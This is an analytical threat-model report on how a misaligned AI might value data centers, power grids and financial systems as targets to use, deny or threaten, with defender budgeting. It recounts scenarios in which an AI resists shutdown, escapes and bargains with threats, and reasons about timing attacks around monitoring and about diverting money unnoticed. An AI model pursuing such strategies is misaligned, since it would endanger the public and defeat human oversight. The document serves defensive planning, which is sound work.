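Suppose there are three data centers. One runs copies of the misaligned AI, another runs a rival AI that helps people to watch for it, and the last handles payments and hospital records but has few chips suited to AI. The misaligned AI might rank them like this:

| Data center | To use | To deny | To threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the misaligned AI | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
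| Runs the rival AI | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Runs payments and hospital records | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An AI that wants computing power would keep the first site running and try to take over the second. If it wants to weaken its opponents, the second site is the obvious target. If it wants to make threats, the hospital records are the most valuable target, because a threat is worth whatever the owner would give up to avoid the loss. The AI could hardly threaten the first site, because carrying out the threat would hurt the AI more than anyone else. A defender who ranked the sites by harm to the public would probably also put the hospital records first, but that ranking would be right only for an AI that makes threats.

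An AI that destroys an asset gains by denying it to others but loses any use it could have made of the asset itself. For most computers and power plants, that loss would be large. An AI that runs on human-built machines needs people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips. If it got rid of those people and one in ten of its chips then failed each year, half would be gone in less than seven years, and the electricity would probably fail long before that. Until it had robots and factories that could do this work, such an AI would lose by destroying the systems it depends on.

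There are exceptions. An AI with copies in many places could sacrifice one site to hurt a rival. One that could achieve its aim in a few weeks would not need the chips to last for years. An AI could also misjudge how much it still needed people.

### Who holds the computing power

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, usually called compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

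The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
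| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that a lot of AI compute is also outside the leading laboratories. The figures for individual developers have probably changed a lot since then, because OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

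These figures are by company rather than by site. If one company manages many data centers together, an AI it trusted might be able to use capacity at all of them, whereas an attacker who wanted to destroy that capacity would have to reach each site separately. The concentration of ownership therefore mainly affects how much data centers are worth to an AI that wants to use them, while the concentration of capacity among sites mainly affects how much they are worth to one that wants to deny them to others.

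Some sites hold a great deal of computing hardware. The original plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Smaller companies may depend on only a few buildings. The Russian technology company Yandex had about six major data centers when Ukraine attacked three of them in October 2026.

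A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, which also limits what an escaped AI could do without their chips. The five largest owners hold 71%, so even an AI that took over every other AI chip would have only 29%.

### Taking over compute or disabling a rival's

How much an AI would gain from disabling a rival's compute depends on how much each side already has. As a simple model, suppose that each side's chance of prevailing equals its share of the compute that the two sides hold, which is one of the two rules for contests that Kovenock and Roberson compare. If the misaligned AI has *a* units and its rival has *r*, then

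the AI's chance of prevailing = *a*/(*a* + *r*).

The AI can improve its chances by taking over compute that neither side was using, disabling some of the rival's compute, or seizing some of it. The table shows the effect of each action on 5 units of compute.

| Units held by the AI and its rival | Chance at the start | Take over 5 unused units | Disable 5 of the rival's | Seize 5 of the rival's |
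|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 | 16.7% | 23.1% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 52.6% | 55.0% |
| 50 and 10 | 83.3% | 84.6% | 90.9% | 91.7% |

If an AI has *a* units of compute and its rival has *r*, gaining a small amount is worth *r*/*a* times as much to the AI as disabling the same amount of the rival's. An AI with a fifth of its rival's compute should therefore value new chips about five times as highly as damage to the rival. Once it has five times as much compute as the rival, it should value the damage about five times as highly as new chips. Seizing the rival's chips is always the best option, but for an AI that is far ahead, it is only slightly better than disabling them.

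Greater skill doesn't change this comparison. If the misaligned AI gets twice as much out of every chip, it is more likely to prevail, but the ratio is still *r*/*a*, counted in chips. Skill can raise or lower the value of a new chip, depending on how far ahead the AI already is, but it changes the value of damaging the rival by the same factor.

Two changes to the model would make denial more attractive to a weak AI. The first is to use Kovenock and Roberson's other rule, under which the side with more force is certain to win, so only the gap between the two sides matters. Gaining a unit and disabling one of the rival's then close the gap equally, and seizing one closes it by twice as much. The second is to allow for the rival's growth. If each of the rival's chips helps it develop better AI or pay for more chips, disabling one now also prevents some of that growth. An AI that expects a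 rival to pull far ahead within months might attack the rival's data centers, even though finding a chip of its own would help it more than disabling one of the rival's.

### What the takeover scenarios describe

The most detailed published example of AIs competing for compute is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from around the start of 2026. A misaligned AI called Agent-4 expects its American developer to shut it down. It treats fleeing on its own as a last resort, because that would leave it with little compute, no powerful allies and no innocent explanation if it were caught. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI. After the United States and China stop running it, Agent-4 spreads copies widely and persuades more than a dozen governments to host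 it. It prefers governments because they have most of the compute and power.

So far, Agent-4 behaves like the weaker side in the table, looking for compute to use and leaving its rival's alone. By the time it spreads its copies, however, the United States has transferred most of the compute of Agent-4's former developer to a rival developer whose AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. That AI will soon overtake the misaligned ones. While both misaligned AIs are stirring up tension, an Iranian drone swarm strikes one of the rival developer's data centers in the UAE. Iran says it wants to slow American progress in AI.

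The strike also serves as a threat. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they use the danger of a wider war to bargain. The three AIs agree to divide the resources of outer space, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to the aligned AI and its human allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese leadership. The accompanying treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. Switching off the same proportion of everyone's chips wouldn't change the chances in the simple model, but it would stop a side that was pulling ahead.

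The scenario shows that all three aims can fit into one consistent story, with the same AI moving from one to another as its position changes, but it is much weaker evidence that events would go this way. It assumes that the human side has an aligned AI with more compute than Agent-4, and without that rival Agent-4 would have had less reason to want the strike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to plan the scenario, finds its pace a bit too fast and its outcome a bit too optimistic. He also acknowledges a flaw in *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that he wrote with colleagues and that this one builds on. In one of its endings, Agent-4 accepts being shut down, but Kokotajlo now thinks it would probably resist, perhaps by escaping from the data center.

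In the other ending, the AI does kill nearly everyone, but not until mid-2030, when it finds that the remaining people are in its way. One would expect that delay from an AI that needed people to keep its computers running for the first few years.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked at a much wider range of writing. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic cost:

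| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| War | 1 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Manipulation of people | 1 |

The 12 scenarios do not treat attacks on data centers as a separate category. In at least two of them, the AI takes over other people's computers to run copies of itself, which fits the view that it would mainly want to use them. In the two infrastructure scenarios, however, an AI pursuing a narrow task, such as perfect computer security, paralyzes vital services along the way. An AI can therefore seriously harm an asset without wanting to use it, deny it to anyone or threaten it.

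These counts are little evidence of which outcomes are likely, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate probabilities. They kept only scenarios whose cost they could estimate, and they note that this may favor extinction, whose cost is unusually easy to estimate. They also left out scenarios in which people gradually lose power without a disaster, because the outcome is too uncertain. This excludes many of the scenarios in which an AI would have the most reason to keep data centers running.

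### What officials would do with compromised data centers

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Current and former officials, along with analysts, played senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, they first had to respond to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals were responsible, and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

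Because RAND scripted the agents' actions, the exercise can't show what a misaligned AI would attack. It is better evidence of how defenders might respond. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, but they listed a few steps that would make sense in any case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but they didn't know which systems to put first, so they used the government's existing list of critical sectors.

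A defender who can isolate a data center quickly makes it less valuable to an AI that wants to use it, much as spare equipment makes a target less valuable to an attacker who wants to destroy it. The AI would gain only the computing it did before the defender cut the site off. But the players doubted that the United States could shut down selected systems on a large scale, and they expected emergency measures to have serious side effects. The threat of isolation does little to deter an AI that expects the government to hesitate.

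### Why an AI might prefer to be invited in

An AI that people willingly use doesn't have to attack anything to get compute. Its owner pays for the chips and electricity, gives it access to other systems, and defends its data centers against everyone else. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes a takeover in which AIs that already hold different important roles work together. Stix and colleagues argue that, before anything goes visibly wrong, AI systems could acquire enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control. On this view, attacking a data center would be a poor choice for an AI, because it would destroy useful chips and might lead people to remove the AI from the positions it already held.

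This argument is strong as long as the AI's position is improving. It becomes weaker if the AI expects people to discover its aims or a rival to overtake it. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success if it acted today and a 50% chance if it waited a year, but discovery during that year would end its chances. If the risk of discovery is 5% a month, the AI has a 54% chance of getting through the year undiscovered, so waiting gives it a 27% chance of success. At 15% a month, waiting gives it only a 7% chance. Acting today and waiting offer the same chance of success when the risk is about 12.5% a month.

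Better monitoring could therefore push a misaligned AI to act earlier, but with less chance of succeeding. In this example, an AI facing the higher risk of discovery succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 27% for one that can safely wait. The defender still gains from monitoring, but should be ready for an attack soon after it improves its monitoring or announces a shutdown.

The argument for waiting also depends on the AI planning well and caring about the long term. A less capable AI could attack at a bad moment, and several misaligned AIs with different aims might fight over the same compute.

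### The strikes on data centers in 2026

People have already attacked data centers in two wars, which gives some evidence of what these targets are worth to human attackers. Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain soon afterwards. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that in some cases firefighting also caused water damage. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that banks, other businesses and government bodies depended on the affected services.

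At the end of April, AWS still couldn't reliably support customers in either country and had suspended their bills. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Cloud companies normally keep each region's computers in separate zones, so that one can fail without stopping the others. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this safeguard failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

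By September 15, AWS had concluded that the customer data in one UAE zone and all of its Bahrain zones was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. AWS was still trying to recover data from two other UAE zones. But the Council on Foreign Relations article quotes AWS as saying that most customers had restarted their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

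In October, Ukraine struck three Yandex data centers in four days. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. They shut down two of the sites completely and parts of the third. Russians had trouble paying for things, ordering taxis and reading their email, and many companies that stored their data with Yandex also lost service.

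Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center and regularly practiced shutting one down and moving its work to the others. It moved the work after the first strike, but traffic on its network fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. By the third strike, its cloud service was in emergency mode, and one analyst concluded that it had run out of spare capacity.

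Later strikes do much more damage because earlier ones use up the spare capacity. Suppose a company has six equal data centers, each running at 80% of capacity. If it loses one, the other five can carry the whole load by running at 96%. If it loses two, the rest can carry only 83% of the load, and if it loses three, only 63%. Giving each site a separate value would therefore badly underestimate the loss from several strikes, as it would for substations that back each other up.

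Yandex's main consumer services were gradually returning by October 12, though Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that engineers were still working on payments. A month later, the company had restored about 97% of the affected cloud data and written off the rest. Customers who had turned on automated backups lost no data, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). The hardware may take longer to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia can't easily replace.

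Ukraine and Iran could deny these computers to their enemies but had no realistic way to use them. But denial was not their only motive. Ukraine was retaliating, and Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

The Gulf strikes also made later threats more believable. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. Insurance for data centers in the region had already become more expensive, and the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for the Stargate campus. The threat may be costing the region money without any new attack, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier damage.

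The strikes show only that two countries at war thought data centers were worth some drones. They don't show that data centers were the best available targets, because nobody outside the two governments knows which other targets they rejected. Russia is also far behind in AI, so the Yandex strikes had little effect on the global AI competition and don't show what an attack on a leading AI developer would achieve.

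### What carries over to an AI attacker

The lessons about physical damage apply no matter who attacks. Repairs take months, spare capacity runs out after a few losses, and backups save data but not chips. It is much harder to infer a misaligned AI's motives from these attacks, because Iran and Ukraine lost nothing when the chips stopped working, whereas a misaligned AI might want those chips for itself. The AI most like these attackers would be one that has safe computers elsewhere and wants to slow down a rival.

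An AI is also easier to copy than to destroy. Disabling a data center would slow a rival AI by leaving it fewer chips to run on, but wouldn't eliminate it if copies existed at other sites. People trying to stop a misaligned AI would face the same problem, which is one reason the players in RAND's exercise worried so much about how far the agents had spread. An AI with many copies could also act at several sites at once, and the Gulf and Yandex strikes show how poorly backup arrangements work when several sites are hit together.

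The threat of retaliation may also affect a misaligned AI differently than it affects a country. A country that strikes a data center has cities and forces that the victim can strike in return. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the misaligned AIs have less to fear from retaliation, because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. A misaligned AI that was comfortably deployed would have more to lose, since people could take away its compute.

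Each aim calls for a different kind of protection. Air defenses and distance between sites help against an attacker who wants to destroy chips, but not against an AI that is already using the chips. To stop that AI, the owner needs to know what its computers are doing and be able to cut a site off. Spare capacity at separate sites helps in both cases. A company that can move a site's work elsewhere will suffer less from a drone strike, and can more easily switch the site off when it suspects that an AI is misusing it. But if the AI also controls the spare sites, the extra capacity gives it more chips to use.

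## What power grids and financial hubs would be worth to a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might want data centers for itself, and these need electricity and someone to pay for the power and chips. It would therefore have an interest in power grids and the financial system even if it never attacked them. If it attacked them to weaken its opponents or win concessions, a target's value would depend on how much damage the attack could do and how quickly people could repair it.

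### The size of a catastrophic grid attack

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the AI policy institute GovAI in July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

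A rough calculation supports the comparison. In December 2015, a cyberattack in Ukraine cut off power to up to 225,000 customers for several hours. Assuming six hours, that is about 56,000 customer-days without power, compared with 700 million person-days in the scenario. At two or three people per customer, the scenario is about 5,000 times larger. E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's center for sharing security information, rated the Ukrainian attack's effect on the power system as low, although the companies involved probably considered it severe.

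The dollar figure is less certain. It works out at about $143 per person per day. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout, Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid* describes a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which almost as many people (93 million) lose power, but the cost is $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. By comparison, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that two 2017 cyberattacks, plausibly the costliest ever, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage.

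Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that rules out a $100 billion attack. The main constraint seems to be coordination, because the attacker would have to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. If an attack required success at all of 50 targets, and each attempt had an independent 95% chance of working, the whole attack would succeed only about 8% of the time. A real attacker could fail at some targets and still succeed, but would also have to keep the power off for a week while repair crews tried to restore it.

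The GovAI study concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly, scenario-specific safety measures. An AI that enabled less skilled people to mount such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to mount one, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict. Attacks causing $10 billion in losses look easier and may be a more useful warning threshold.

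All of this concerns people who misuse AI, so applying it to a misaligned AI is an inference. If coordination is the main constraint, an AI with many copies might have an advantage over a human team. Copies that share strengths and mistakes would also tend to succeed or fail together, which would make complete success more likely than 8%. But if an AI that capable would be more dangerous in other areas, it would probably have better ways to get what it wanted than blacking out a country.

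### Adding up smaller attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the harm from many separate attacks instead of one coordinated campaign. In each of their nine models,

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success.

For example, ten attackers who each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $50 million of harm per success, cause an expected $50 million of harm a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold.

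Two of the nine models cover skilled attackers who disrupt infrastructure, one at a small facility and the other at a large one. Comparing them is meant to show whether AI makes it feasible to attack larger, better-defended targets. The AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine models, and no one factor explained most of the increase.

The infrastructure estimates need particular caution because nine human experts assessed only a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other attack models, the AI-related estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Where both kinds of estimate exist, the language models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts' figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI they treated as "current"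 is now more than a year old.

Neither study found a single bottleneck that defenders could rely on. But a week-long national blackout would require dozens of attacks to succeed at once, and the expected harm from separate attacks is little help in estimating how likely that is.

### What attacks on grids have done

Recent cyberattacks on power systems have had little effect on supply. On December 29, 2025, attackers struck 30 Polish wind and solar installations and a large plant that produces heat and electricity. According to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security team, they also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Its operators responded quickly, so the plant had only a short outage and the heating stayed on. Cyber Daily reports that the coordinated attack caused no power cuts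 but damaged some equipment beyond repair.

In July 2026, a cyberattack reportedly linked to Iran shut down a small British generator for four days. The energy minister said nobody lost power, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The government has not publicly blamed Iran.

Physical attacks have done far more damage. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in March that Russia had damaged more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity since October 2025, and that repair crews had partially restored 3.5 GW.

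| Attack | Effect on electricity supply | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, Ukraine, 2015 | Up to 225,000 customers lost power | Several hours |
| Cyberattacks, Poland, 2025 | No power cuts | One plant had a short outage |
| Cyberattack, Britain, 2026 | Nobody lost power | One small generator was off for four days |
| Missiles and drones, Ukraine, winter 2025–26 | More than 9 GW of capacity damaged | Over 60% of it not even partially restored by March |

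Russia had to keep repeating its strikes to maintain even this physical damage. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia destroys 8.5 GW of Ukraine's power generation, $1 billion urgently needed* (2026) quotes the economy minister as saying that Russia systematically struck some plants again after crews had repaired them. The figures come from a government that was asking for aid and had a reason to stress the damage, but exaggeration can't explain why the strikes did so much more damage than the cyberattacks. An attacker who wants to keep a country without power has to keep attacking, which gives the defender repeated chances to stop the attacks.

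The record of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes AI speeding up attacks on water systems and power plants. The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, but a senior energy official quoted in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) said that attackers have more targets as the grid expands to keep up with AI.

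### When an AI needs the power itself

A blackout also switches off computers that the AI might be using. In the simple model of competition for compute, the AI's chance of prevailing equals its share of the chips that it and its rival hold. Suppose the AI has 10 units and its rival has 50, so its chance is 16.7%. A long blackout then disables every chip in one region:

| AI's chips in the region | Rival's chips in the region | AI's chance after the blackout |
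|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 11.1% |

The blackout helps the AI only if the region holds a larger share of the rival's chips than of the AI's own. Even then, the AI would do better to disable the rival's data centers directly, if it could, and keep its own running.

Large data centers usually have emergency generators, so an outage of a few hours might not switch off either side's chips. A longer outage would hurt an AI in ways the model leaves out. People couldn't make new chips or replace broken parts, and they might investigate the cause. If the damage was physical, Ukraine's experience suggests that power might take months to return.

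This argument is weaker for an AI whose data centers have their own power plants. It also fails if the AI thinks a short period of confusion is worth more than the lost computing, for instance because the people watching it would be cut off too. For the same reason, a threat to black out a region is most believable from an AI that does not need that region's electricity.

### Many small sources

Spreading generation among many small plants makes each one a less valuable target. Suppose a region needs 800 megawatts (MW) of power and has 1,000 MW of capacity, divided equally among its plants:

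| Number of plants | Shortage if one fails | Failures needed to cut supply to half of demand or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 MW | 1 |
| 2 | 300 MW | 2 |
| 4 | 50 MW | 3 |
| 10 | None | 6 |
| 100 | None | 60 |

With ten or more plants, the spare capacity covers the loss of any one, so an attacker with a single strike gains almost nothing. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that dispersal would make the US grid more resilient by greatly increasing the number of targets an enemy has to disrupt. In Ukraine, wind turbines and small gas plants are more complicated and expensive for Russia to attack than large plants, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). The agency's *Key lessons from Ukraine can inform energy resilience planning worldwide* adds that they are also easier to restore.

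Building enough small plants is slow. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's distributed generation program has failed*, the former head of Ukraine's grid operator says the country needed 7,000 MW of small plants but built only about 700 MW of gas generation over several years. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine counted more, about 1,800 MW of small gas-fired plants in July 2026, but that is still only about a quarter of the 7,000 MW he says the country needed. Green Deal Ukraina's *Ukraine's energy resilience playbook* recommends small plants as an addition to large ones, not a replacement. It also notes that total capacity is a poor measure of what keeps a grid stable, so a plant's size alone does not determine its value as a target.

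The table assumes that an attacker has to disable each plant separately. If one control system runs all 100 plants, losing that system is as damaging as losing the single large plant. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that decentralization has given cyberattackers many more ways to get in. A paper described by Carnegie Mellon University finds that the risk is concentrated in the digital controls and argues against treating the whole supply chain as equally urgent.

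In the Polish attack, the attackers reached 30 small installations in one coordinated operation, so the large number of sites did not keep them out. But nobody lost power, as the table predicts when each plant is small compared with the spare capacity. An attacker sending missiles would have needed at least one for each site, but dispersal would help much less against a misaligned AI working through software unless the sites also had separate controls.

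### How trouble spreads from one bank

In finance, an attack can spread because banks rely on incoming payments to make their own. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, uses records from the main US network for large payments between banks. It simulates a cyberattack that stops one bank from sending payments for a day but not from receiving them, so the bank accumulates money that others need. The study counts another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves are far enough below their usual level.

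If the attack hits one of the five most active banks, it impairs 6% of the other institutions on average. Several of these are very large, so together they hold 38% of bank assets outside the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the share of assets at 31%. Adding 31% for each of the five banks would give 155% of the network, so their target values overlap and a defender can't simply add them.

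When other banks hold back payments to protect their reserves, the impaired share barely rises, but the withheld payments can exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. Banks could make many of these payments later, so the total does not measure lost output. If the attack continues, the average shortage of reserves rises from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

Valuing each bank separately would miss two dangers. First, smaller banks can matter as a group. On 9% of days, some set of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could impair at least one of the largest institutions if they all stopped making payments. Including similarly small branches of foreign banks raises this to 72% of days. Second, a shared supplier can link banks that have little else in common. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated the failure of a supplier with several large and medium-sized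 clients, and it impaired banks holding an average of 60% of assets.

Some institutions, called financial market utilities, exist to settle payments or trades for all the others. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American federal regulators, keeps a list of utilities whose failure could spread serious problems through the financial system, and put eight on it in 2012. The list is far more selective than the national asset database, which has 77,069 entries, but it doesn't rank the eight or estimate what losing one would cost. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if utilities that help banks save on reserves stopped working, banks would have to process additional payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

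The central bank can reduce some of this damage by lending banks the reserves they lack, much as stockpiled goods reduce the damage from losing a factory. No institution can create missing electricity the way a central bank can create reserves. The $1 trillion shortage on the fifth day equaled about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time, so the loans would be large but possible. However, they would not repair corrupted records, and banks might be unable to resume normal payments until somebody established who owed what to whom.

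### Stealing money or using it quietly

An AI that wants money has little reason to stop the payment systems it would need to spend it. A financial institution's value as a target therefore depends on whether the AI wants to steal or to disrupt. The central institution whose failure would do the most harm may be less useful to a thief than an ordinary bank with weak checks on its accounts.

Known thefts are small compared with what leading AI developers spend. In the 2016 theft that Eisenbach and colleagues describe, criminals used fraudulent messages to take more than $100 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank in New York. At the rate OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, $100 million would last about 18 hours. An AI trying to match that spending would need such a theft more than once a day, and each one would make discovery more likely. A smaller operation that needed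 only to rent some computers and pay a few people could last much longer on the same money.

Victims can lose much more than thieves gain. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that a data breach disclosed in 2017 cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in security improvements. Most of that $1.8 billion went to lawyers, customers and security suppliers. A defender who treated that total as the thief's gain would overestimate how attractive such data was.

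Secrecy also matters more to a thief than to an attacker who wants disruption. Eisenbach and colleagues note that financial companies took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, and that an attacker may have an incentive to stay hidden. Large outages attract attention immediately. According to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, bank outages and a separate breach of customer data made national headlines in the United States in November 2026, although officials found no evidence that the wider run of failures was connected or malicious.

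An AI trusted to manage accounts or run a business might not have to steal. It could direct money toward its own aims in amounts too small to attract attention. Backup payment systems would not prevent this, but spending limits and independent checks on transactions would help, even at institutions too small to affect the payment network.

### Ranking the three classes

The following ranking is a judgment, not a result from any of the studies. It compares how much a typical important target in each class would be worth to a misaligned AI that depends on human-run infrastructure but has copies in several places.

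| AI's aim | Data centers | Power grids | Financial hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the asset | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| To deny it to opponents | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| To threaten it | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

An AI that wants to use assets should value data centers most because they hold the chips. Money comes next because it can buy computing and human help. The AI usually gets electricity without controlling the grid, so seizing the grid would add little. If the AI wants to deny assets to a rival, the rival's data centers are the most precise target, while a blackout might also cut power to the AI's own chips. Financial hubs are the least useful target for this purpose because a rival can keep running for some time while payments are late, and the central bank can help.

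Grids rank first as targets to threaten because a long blackout would harm almost everyone, but this is the least certain of the three rankings. If the AI itself needed the region's power, its threat to attack banks might be more believable.

One real case is loosely consistent with ranking data centers first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked part of the AI industry rather than a grid or a bank, but a single incident is weak evidence of what a more capable system would choose.

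To apply the cut-off rule, suppose the AI wants to use assets and values data centers at 100, financial hubs at 50 and grids at 20. These scores are invented, and each class counts as one target. With a budget of 1 and the same e^(−*x*) success curve as before, the defender should spend 0.85 on data centers and 0.15 on financial hubs, which lowers the AI's expected gain from attacking either one to 42.9. Grids get nothing because the AI would gain only 20 from them even if they were undefended. They would get money only if the budget rose above 2.53 or their score rose above 42.9.

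Here, "nothing" means no extra protection against a misaligned AI, but grids would still need protection against storms, criminals and hostile states. Which asset gets no extra protection depends on the AI's aim. With the same three scores in a different order, a defender expecting an AI that wants to deny assets to others would give financial hubs no extra protection, and one expecting an AI that wants to make threats would give data centers none. If the defender prepared for an AI that wants to use assets but faced one that makes threats, the grid would have no extra protection and be worth 100 to the attacker.

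A defender who doesn't know the AI's aim could split the budget equally between data centers and grids. The AI's expected gain would then be at most 60.7 under any of the three aims, compared with 42.9 if the defender knew the aim and planned for it. Financial hubs, which never score above 50, would get no extra money.
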